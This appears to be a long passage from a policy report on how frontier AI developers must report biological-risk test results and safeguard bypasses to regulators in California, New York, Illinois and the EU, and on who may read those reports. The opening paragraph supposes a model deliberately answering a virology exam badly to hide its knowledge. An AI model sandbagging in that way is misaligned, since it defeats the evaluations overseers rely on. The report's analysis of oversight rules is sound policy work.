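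That exception could occasionally cover a biological test, such as a virology exam that a model deliberately answered badly to hide what it knew. The exam was not designed to bring out deception, so the exclusion for such evaluations might not apply. The developer would have to judge whether hiding an ability subverts its "controls or monitoring" and whether the behaviour demonstrated an increase in catastrophic risk. If both were true, the developer would have to report the deception, and would find it hard to explain the increased risk without mentioning the biology.

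It is less clear whether developers must report a foiled plot, in which someone makes a biological weapon with a model's help and the police find it before anyone is exposed. The wording of the definition suggests that this is not an incident, because no harm has resulted. But the committee's analysis gives the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident that developers must report immediately. The committee's reading makes better sense as policy, since a report made only after casualties is too late to prevent them, and a cautious developer would report the discovery. Neither reading covers a red-team result, because the testers were not trying to make a weapon.

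A developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours. The report must go to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which need not be Cal OES. According to the committee's analysis, the developer still has the rest of the 15 days to report to Cal OES, which could therefore learn of a biological emergency two weeks after the police.

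### How Cal OES protects the reports

Developers submit reports through a secure portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page lists two types of confidential submission, critical safety incident reports and periodic summaries of internal-use assessments. Members of the public can also report incidents, so an outside testing firm could use the portal, but only the developer is required to report.

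Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports related to internal use from unauthorised access and to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". This resembles the rule for classified information, but the law does not require security clearances or set a standard for storage. It also contains no penalty for an official who leaks a report, whereas the Defense Production Act makes such a leak punishable by prison. The need-to-know rule does not cover reports of incidents that did not involve internal use, such as a customer using a released model to make a weapon.

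The California Public Records Act lets anyone request state records, but SB 53 exempts internal-use assessments and incident reports submitted to Cal OES. The Legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. The exemption lets Cal OES refuse a request, but it does not ban disclosure.

SB 53's exemption from records requests closely follows its reporting duties, which creates two further problems. An urgent notice sent to the police is not a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so the police would have to rely on other exemptions to withhold it. And if the developer in the example voluntarily told Cal OES about its finding, SB 53 would not clearly exempt that disclosure, because the finding is neither an incident nor, on the narrow reading, an assessment of internal use. A careful company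 lawyer might therefore advise against sending it.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the four kinds of incident. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

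| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
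| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Staff who may read internal-use reports | Those with a specific need to know | Those "authorized to know" | Those with a specific need to know |
| Result on a model meant for release | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary; from 2028, an outside auditor may also see what the developer redacted |

The shorter deadlines would bring faster warning of an attack, but they do not apply to the example finding, which does not count as an incident in any of the three states.

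New York could close the gap without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amendment as printed in January, allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to request confidential biological results before a release. It would first need a way to keep them confidential, because the Act exempts only incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law. The exemption for internal-use assessments also cites section 1421, although the duty to send summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook this error, since the exemption would otherwise have little purpose.

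Illinois instead relies on private auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance with their safety and transparency duties. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the task, including unredacted versions of published reports. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. State officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report, and the developer may still apply the redactions if they request access.

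In the example, a private auditor in Illinois could therefore read the biologists' scores, but state officials could not. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework and published what it should. An audit could find that a developer had fully complied even if its model was dangerous, and the audit would usually come months after release.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

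The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission requested comments on a policy statement under which a state law such as Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the Commission has the power to displace state law. By late November none of these efforts had produced a statute.

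Congress can override state law, and SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" might exempt duties already in force. If it did not, the bill would probably end both of California's confidential channels. On November 19 Trahan proposed a version that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones.

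Biological risk is among the subjects on which states have the weakest claim to act alone. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, told a Washington panel in December that states should keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's online safety. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Yet because Congress has not acted, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies in Utah to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with Trump still in the White House, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any federal law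 as uncertain.

Some reports could bypass California even without a preemption law. Cal OES may accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, and the federal rule would not have to require developers to send California a copy. New York would still require a copy. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal entity. If a testing agreement with CAISI counted as such a contract and barred the developer from sharing the results, the developer could lawfully leave them out of its summaries to Cal OES.

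## What must developers tell the EU AI Office about biological risk?

The European Union can receive far more detail about biological tests than California does, but mostly through a voluntary code. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission of those models and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice also promise to send a Model Report, containing their evaluation results and samples of the model's answers, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Some samples from biological evaluations may be hazardous.

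### What the Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for general models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is presumed to belong in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers set aside computing power long before they train a model, according to the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so they can give notice before training ends. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, usually with little more than a figure for computing power, and need not include test results. A developer may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no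 systemic risk, and might offer poor biology scores as evidence. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer never gave notice.

The main duties are in Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Only the duty on incidents mentions telling the AI Office anything. Article 55 requires testing but sets no date for handing over the results, whereas Biden's order made companies hand over the results of any biological tests they had run but did not require them to run any.

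Developers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that explains how developers can meet Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

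OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on biological risk. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, still has to meet Article 55. The Code's delivery dates and rules on samples do not bind it, and it could send the Commission much the same material in another form or argue that different evidence is adequate. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents, test models itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

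Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What goes into a Model Report

Under the Code, every signatory must assess four named risks. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making weapons more destructive or accessible to more people. Signatories therefore cannot leave biology out by deciding that it is irrelevant to their model.

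For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not reached. These levels go into the developer's safety framework, a standing document that the AI Office receives unredacted within five business days of the developer approving it. A framework that met the Code's standard should give officials something close to the threshold score that thezvi found missing from Anthropic's reports. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest level that any of its models has reached. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before release, so officials may have a forecast of biological risk before they see any results for the new model.

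The Model Report then describes how the developer built the model, which versions are on sale or in use, and how their safeguards differ. Next, the developer gives a detailed justification for accepting the risk. In the example finding, the developer would have to explain why it could release a model that had reached its biological threshold, and how much margin for error it had allowed. It would also have to list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail, such as somebody finding a new wording that defeats the strengthened safeguards.

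The evidence for this argument must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The developer describes the tasks, the scoring, the techniques it used to draw out the model's full ability, and how the scores compare with those of humans and other versions of the model. The AI Office therefore receives most of the details of how the red-teaming was done, including some that developers tend to omit from their system cards. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability.

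The most sensitive requirement is that developers supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results independently. Developers must send many more if the AI Office asks. Because the samples are random, developers cannot choose only harmless ones.

The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of hazardous requests. Five random samples from a test with that refusal rate would have about a 90% chance of containing no refusals. Some of the answers might be wrong or useless, but officials would have to store them on the assumption that some were correct and useful.

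In the example finding, five random samples might miss the answers that helped the biologists most. But the developer must supply any transcript that "materially" informs understanding of a risk, which would very likely include the transcripts behind the biologists' improved scores. The report must also describe the safeguards and their limitations. The Code does not expressly ask for the wording of a bypass that the developer has since blocked, but the inputs would include that wording if one of those transcripts recorded the bypass.

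Developers may therefore end up sending hazardous transcripts to the AI Office, and the Code has no exception for information hazards. Developers may remove details that would undermine safeguards from the summary they publish, but not from the version they send to the Office. A recital allows the level of detail to vary in proportion to the risk, and small companies may shorten their reports, but neither provision would help a large developer whose model had reached its biological threshold.

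Outside testers' reports also go into the Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. If a developer's contract with SecureBio barred sharing SecureBio's report with regulators, the developer could leave the report out but would still have to send its own account of any relevant results. Outside testers still decide whether to publish their findings, and they can tell the AI Office directly what access and resources the developer gave them. A developer that used no outside testers must justify that choice.

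Finally, the developer describes in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of future versions may differ. This is the only part of the report that covers models that do not yet exist.

### When the report arrives

Measure 7.7 of the Code requires developers to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the EU market. They may provide a public link or use a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. Only the secure channel would be suitable for an unredacted biological report.

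A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must then send an interim report without delay. This must include the justification for accepting the risk and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the evaluation results or the samples. Officials could therefore receive the developer's argument up to three weeks before the evidence they need to check it.

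For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. If it placed the model on the EU market that day, its full report to the AI Office was due the same day, or on December 8 with the longest permitted delay. SecureBio published its summary on December 2, so the public could have learned of the fault in the early version six days before the AI Office was due to receive the full report. OpenAI had fixed the fault before release, and the Code would not have required it to warn the AI Office while it did so.

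The developer must update the report if something materially undermines the report's argument that the risk is acceptable, such as a large gain in capability from further training. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. A signatory that adapted a general model for biologists, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-6, would need to update the report if the adaptation materially changed the model's capabilities. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

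A developer that cancelled a model's release would have no release date by which to send a Model Report, which would leave a gap in reporting, as it does in California. The Commission might still know that the model existed, because the developer could already have sent its Article 52 notice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, the rules can apply to a model kept inside the company if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others.

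### What US classification would do to the EU's copy

Under the Code, a developer may redact the Model Report it sends to the AI Office only where national security law requires it to. Most signatories with frontier models are American, so US secrecy law could limit what the AI Office sees.

US officials could not ordinarily classify the example finding, but they could classify similar results from CAISI's testers, and perhaps an agency's copy of the company's report. If US law barred the developer from sharing the classified material, it could remove that material from the Model Report. The AI Office would still receive the conclusion and the argument for accepting the risk, but possibly not the scores and transcripts that supported them. Measure 7.7 does not require the developer to describe what it removed or say which law required the removal.

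If the AI Office received the full report before US officials classified an agency's copy, the EU's copy would remain complete, because Executive Order 13526 gives American officials no authority over documents that the Commission holds. Only the EU's own confidentiality rules would protect it. The next update might have gaps, and AI Office staff could tell roughly what was missing by comparing it with the earlier version.

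The exception covers only redactions that a law requires. An informal request from a US agency not to share a finding abroad would not qualify, and neither would the confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act, which binds officials but leaves a company free to share its own records. Nuclear findings, however, would be secret from the start under the "born classified" reading, so the developer would have to withhold them. A Model Report could therefore include biological results but omit nuclear ones.

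A developer that disliked sending dangerous transcripts abroad would have some reason to welcome classification, since it would remove the duty to send them. The Code also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among acceptable tests. These test a model on stand-ins for secret knowledge, so a developer can report the scores without disclosing the secrets.

### Serious incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines in days, which depend on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

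| What happened | Deadline for the first report | A case involving biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An attack puts a major hospital permanently out of use |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days | Thieves copy the version without safeguards |
| A death | 10 days | Someone dies from a weapon that the model helped to make |
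| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Victims become seriously ill but survive |

The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. The EU rule on theft is stricter than California's law, which counts stolen weights as an incident only if death or injury results. The ten-day deadline for deaths is much longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow from January 2027.

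The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds an analysis of the causes, which must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any way someone got around the safeguards. After a biological attack, the final report could be more dangerous than any Model Report, since it would describe a method that had worked. The exception for redactions is also narrower than in Measure 7.7, because it covers only redactions that other EU law requires. If US officials had classified part of the evidence, an American developer could not fully satisfy both the Code and US law, and it would almost certainly obey US law, which carries criminal penalties.

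All four deadlines depend on harm or a breach that has already happened. The testers in the example finding obtained dangerous answers, but nobody fell ill and nobody stole anything, so no deadline applies. The Code has a separate term, "near miss", for when a serious incident could have happened but did not. A police raid that stopped someone from releasing a pathogen would fit that definition, but a controlled test before a model's release probably would not, since the testers did not intend to make a weapon.

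Even a near miss does not trigger the deadline for an incident report, but it is one of the Code's examples of a reason to update the Model Report. If testers found the gap in the safeguards a week after release, the developer would probably also have to update the Model Report, because its argument for accepting the risk would have assumed that the safeguards worked. California has no equivalent duty to report such a gap to officials. The EU duty is not urgent, though, because the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and then five business days to send it.

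### Are biological design models covered?

These duties apply only to models that the Act counts as general-purpose. That is doubtful for models that design biological molecules, such as ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest.

The doubt comes mainly from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under paragraph 17, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

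Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the AI Office could cover such models without changing the law, and she offers two routes in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025). One is to treat protein sequences as a language, since paragraph 17 does not specify human language. The other is to use paragraph 20, which covers models that do not meet the usual criterion but "exceptionally" show significant generality and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3, for example, handles sequence, structure and function, and other biological tools can build on its output.

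Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, also want ESM3 covered but conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate it meaningfully at present. They cite paragraph 19 of the guidelines, where the Commission explains that models trained on language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of data gives such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems and those that can produce speech only for a narrow set of tasks. These passages make Hopkins's first route hard to defend, because protein sequences do not let a model communicate with people. Her second route is more promising because paragraph 20 does not mention language, but its use of "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission meant it for rare cases.

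The Act's text gives some support to both sides. One recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion. The next recital's examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models with systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. That mention would be odd if legislators had wanted to exclude every model that works with such sequences, but a model that handles both biological sequences and ordinary text would also fit the list.

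Another difficulty is that the two articles disagree about the computing power used to train ESM3. Hopkins gives about 10^24 operations for the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters, while Qureshi and colleagues give almost the same number for the smallest. A common way to estimate the figure is to multiply parameters by training tokens (the small units of data a model learns from) and then by six. With the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives about 5 × 10^23 operations for the largest model and 6 × 10^21 for the smallest, so Hopkins's attribution is much more plausible. If she is right, the smallest model falls well below the 10^23 criterion, even if protein sequences count as language. It is also the only version that anyone can download and run without the company's safety filters.

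The largest version would have exceeded the separate threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it used about a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as evaluations of their capabilities, but only if they are general-purpose.

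Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- designate ESM3 under a broad reading of "generality";
- remove or loosen the language criterion in the guidelines;
- amend the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose;
- use other EU laws, such as export controls.

They prefer to combine the first two, which need no new legislation. Hopkins would rather have general guidance than decisions on individual models, because developers might never bring borderline models to the AI Office.

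How much the gap matters depends on how much such models help an attacker, which researchers dispute. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they base their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without testing anyone. If the Commission designated ESM3, Article 55 would require its provider to run such tests. The provider would probably have until August 2027 to comply, because ESM3 was on the market before August 2025. Users who have already downloaded the smallest version could keep running it whatever the tests found.

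## Who in the EU may see a report, and what binds them to secrecy?

A developer that sends a Model Report to the AI Office is giving it to the European Commission. The AI Office's staff read it first, and the Commission may then share some or all of it with its other staff, independent experts, national officials and contractors. One article of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on all of them, but the penalties for a leak come from other laws and from contracts.

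### What Article 78 protects

The EU AI Act's *Article 78 Confidentiality* has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep confidential what they obtain in their work. They must protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the Act's effective implementation, including inspections, investigations and audits;
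- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- information classified under EU or national law.

In the example finding, the test methods and the biologists' scores would probably count as confidential business information. The public security interest would also cover the transcripts and the wording that got past the safeguards, so officials would have to protect them even if the developer did not consider them trade secrets. The only exceptions in paragraph 1 come from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive and include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, but they apply to trade secrets and not to the other four interests.

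Paragraph 2 lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity and delete data when they no longer need it. The "strictly necessary" limit is in tension with the Code of Practice, which requires random samples. A developer could argue that hazardous samples are unnecessary when the score already shows the danger, and the AI Office could reply that it cannot check a score without reading some answers. Developers could cite the deletion rule when asking officials to destroy old transcripts, but the rule sets no date, and officials need earlier reports to make sense of updates.

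In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci argues that Article 78 makes regulators justify their access while companies can delay them simply by claiming secrecy. He would give companies 30 days to substantiate a claim, after which regulators would automatically see the material in a secure setting. His criticism is weaker for Model Reports because Article 78 restricts what authorities may request and disclose but gives companies no right to refuse a request, and signatories have promised largely unredacted reports. His objection that Article 78 sets out no procedure for secure access is stronger, and this gap matters more when the material is a hazardous transcript.

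Article 78 mentions security clearances only in paragraph 3, which concerns AI used by police, border and immigration authorities and so does not apply to Model Reports. When one of these authorities has developed certain high-risk AI systems itself, only regulators with an appropriate clearance may read the technical documentation. Article 78 does not require a clearance to read a transcript in which a model helps with a biological weapon.

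Under paragraph 4, the authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could tell a national health ministry about a gap in a released model's safeguards. Anyone required to give information under a member state's criminal law must also still do so, despite the duty of confidentiality.

Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU, but only where necessary and only in countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. CAISI might not qualify even if the United States signed one, because it tests models by agreement with developers and does not regulate them.

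### When the duty began

Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025, although most of its chapter took effect a year later. The EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists it separately with the August 2025 date, and the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The second wave of AI Act provisions enters into force* gives the same date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, did not change this date. The duties of general-purpose model developers also began on August 2, 2025, so the AI Office has been subject to Article 78 for as long as it has been able to receive Model Reports.

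### Rules and penalties for each group

Article 78 sets no penalty for a leak. It requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so the consequences depend on who is responsible for the leak.

| Who | Other secrecy rules | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office and other Commission staff | Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union; Article 17 of the EU Staff Regulations | Disciplinary measures, from a written warning to dismissal, sometimes with a reduced pension |
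| Scientific panel | Article 339; a signed declaration of confidentiality; the Commission's security rules | "All appropriate measures", including dismissal from the panel |
| National officials | National law on official or professional secrets | Vary by country, for example up to five years in prison in Germany and one year in France |
| Contractors | Contract terms; national law on trade secrets | Loss of the contract, damages, and in serious cases exclusion from EU tenders |

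Article 339 forbids EU officials and committee members to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, especially information about companies, even after they leave their posts. The Staff Regulations also forbid staff to disclose, without authorisation, anything they learn in the line of duty that is not already public. Unlike the US Defense Production Act, neither rule makes a leak a crime. A member state could prosecute an AI Office employee for leaking a transcript only if its own law made that an offence.

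Article 78 treats the Commission as a single body, so it does not stop the AI Office from passing a report to the Commission's health-emergency staff, who may know more about a pathogen. The Commission's internal security rules, in Decision 2015/443, are stricter because they treat information covered by professional secrecy as "sensitive non-classified information", which only people with a need to know may receive. The Commission adopted these rules itself and can change them without the European Parliament's consent.

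According to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation, officials need the company's agreement before using information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This limit does not cover staff who prepare for biological attacks.

### The scientific panel

In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so up to 12 of the 60 may come from elsewhere. Members may not work for an AI developer during their term, or have a contract with one that could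 affect their independence. The rules do not require a security clearance, although the Commission considers "security concerns" when it assigns tasks.

The regulation does not give panel members automatic access to Model Reports. It describes how they can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer:

1. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads a task, and two contributors.
2. The rapporteur asks for the documents, with the support of at least a third of the panel, which means 20 members.
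3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request whether it is necessary and proportionate.
4. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to request the documents from the developer.
5. The rapporteur declares that they will use the documents only for the stated purpose, and describes how they will keep them confidential.
6. The rapporteur and contributors get access through secure means for a limited time.

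The AI Office can refuse access at the fifth step if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. These steps are the most detailed controls in the EU's published rules on reading a developer's documents, but they cover documents that the Commission requests for the panel. If the AI Office instead showed an expert a Model Report that it already had, the expert's duty of secrecy would still apply, but the regulation does not clearly require the time limit or the written safeguards.

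Dismissal is a mild penalty for an expert whose term lasts two years, and it has no effect on one whose term has ended. The Commission must publish the experts' names and CVs, which helps the public check their independence but also helps foreign intelligence services identify targets.

### Alerts from the panel

The EU AI Act's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) also allows the panel to warn the AI Office on its own initiative. The panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being treated as a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The alert may include information that the panel gathered itself (EU AI Act, 2024), so it need not depend on confidential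 documents. For example, an expert who read SecureBio's public summary of its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra could have proposed an alert based on it.

An alert needs a simple majority of members, or 31 out of 60. Once the AI Office has all the information it has asked for, it has two weeks to decide whether to act, for instance by requesting documents or evaluating the model. If it decides not to act, it must close the alert.

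The voting rule conflicts with the limits on access. If the evidence came from documents obtained for the panel, only the rapporteur and the two contributors could read it, yet at least 28 other members would have to vote for the alert, relying on their colleagues' judgement or on public evidence. This keeps hazardous content among three people, but it could delay an alert about a finding that only they have seen.

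### National authorities and contractors

National authorities do not normally receive Model Reports, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. But if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system without information about the underlying model, Article 75 of the AI Act lets it request that information from the AI Office. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. These investigations would rarely require transcripts of biological red-teaming, since they might concern, for example, software that screens job applicants.

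The 2026 regulation adds a route for sharing information about products, such as chatbots, that developers build on their own models. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors to help monitor these products, and it must share the resulting information with the relevant national authorities. Details of a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards could therefore reach several countries even if the Model Report stayed in Brussels. How strongly the law deters a leak would then depend on the country.

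Contractors can build biological tests for the Commission without reading Model Reports. If they also run the tests, they will produce hazardous transcripts that may not appear in any developer's report. Article 78 covers these transcripts because it applies to anyone involved in applying the Act.

Outside experts may also evaluate models on the Commission's behalf, under a separate Commission regulation that includes rules for selecting them. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft let the Commission request access to source code and model weights, with confidentiality protections. Access to the weights could be riskier than access to a Model Report, because a leaked transcript contains only a few answers, while someone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards and ask it anything.

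### Requests from the public

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can ask for a document the Commission holds, including one a company sent it. A journalist could therefore request a Model Report. The Commission would normally consult the developer but make the decision itself, and either the journalist or the developer could challenge that decision in the EU's General Court.

The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, whereas California's exemption is not mandatory. No competing public interest can override the EU exception, which would protect the transcripts in the example finding and the wording of the bypass.

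Other parts of the report have weaker protection. The exceptions for commercial interests and for investigations do not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the Commission must release any part of a document that no exception covers. A journalist would have a reasonable case for seeing the developer's argument that the risk was acceptable, or the number of biologists in the study.

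It is uncertain how far a general claim of commercial secrecy would protect the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, Spina Alì and Yu (2021) thought that the draft AI Act unreasonably favoured secrecy, and proposed access on request, as in medicines regulation. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report that PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep confidential, because the company had not shown specifically how disclosing particular passages would harm it. But EU courts presume that the Commission's files on mergers and cartels are confidential, and the Commission would probably argue that the same presumption covers its supervision of AI models.

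### Could the Commission classify a report?

Decision 2015/444 sets out the EU's four classification levels for the Commission, which are EU Restricted, EU Confidential, EU Secret and EU Top Secret. The level depends on how much an unauthorised disclosure could harm the EU or its member states. Unlike the US executive order, the decision has no ownership condition. It also treats an institution as the originator of information that enters the EU's system under its authority, even if someone else created it. The Commission could therefore probably classify its copy of the example finding, and could more clearly classify the AI Office's own analysis.

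A marking of EU Confidential or higher would have several effects:

- readers would need a security clearance as well as a need to know;
- staff would have to keep the report in secured areas and on approved computer systems;
- contractors would generally need clearance for their premises;
- the Commission could normally share the report only with non-EU countries that have a suitable security agreement with the EU, as the United States has had since 2007.

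Panel members without a clearance would lose access to a classified report, and some of them may be the experts best able to judge the biology. Classification would not affect the developer's own records.

Classification would also change how the Commission handled requests from the public for documents. Only cleared staff could deal with a request for a document marked EU Confidential or higher, and the Commission could release the document only with the originator's consent. These special rules apply to documents from EU institutions, governments and international organisations, so they clearly cover the AI Office's analysis but may not cover a report written by a company. The rules also allow secrecy to last longer than 30 years, the limit under the ordinary public-security exception.

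EU Restricted is a milder option. Readers must have a briefing and a need to know, but no clearance, so the scientific panel could still take part. The marking would impose stricter storage and transmission rules than a Model Report gets as sensitive non-classified information. The special rules on public requests would not apply, because they start at EU Confidential.

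## How have governments protected sensitive information without classifying it?

The US government has long kept some unclassified information from the public, including lists of the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and the security plans of chemical plants. Congress passed a separate law for each of these subjects but has passed none for biological red-team results, so the protection of results held by the federal government depends mostly on general rules.

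### What a CUI marking does

Federal agencies used to mark sensitive documents with more than a hundred labels of their own, such as "For Official Use Only". In November 2010, President Obama's Executive Order 13556 replaced them with a single system, controlled unclassified information (CUI). According to the National Archives' *What's the distinction between CUI and FOIA*, CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. An official can mark a document as CUI only if it fits a category in a public registry, not merely because they think it is dangerous. The registry cites the rule behind each category.

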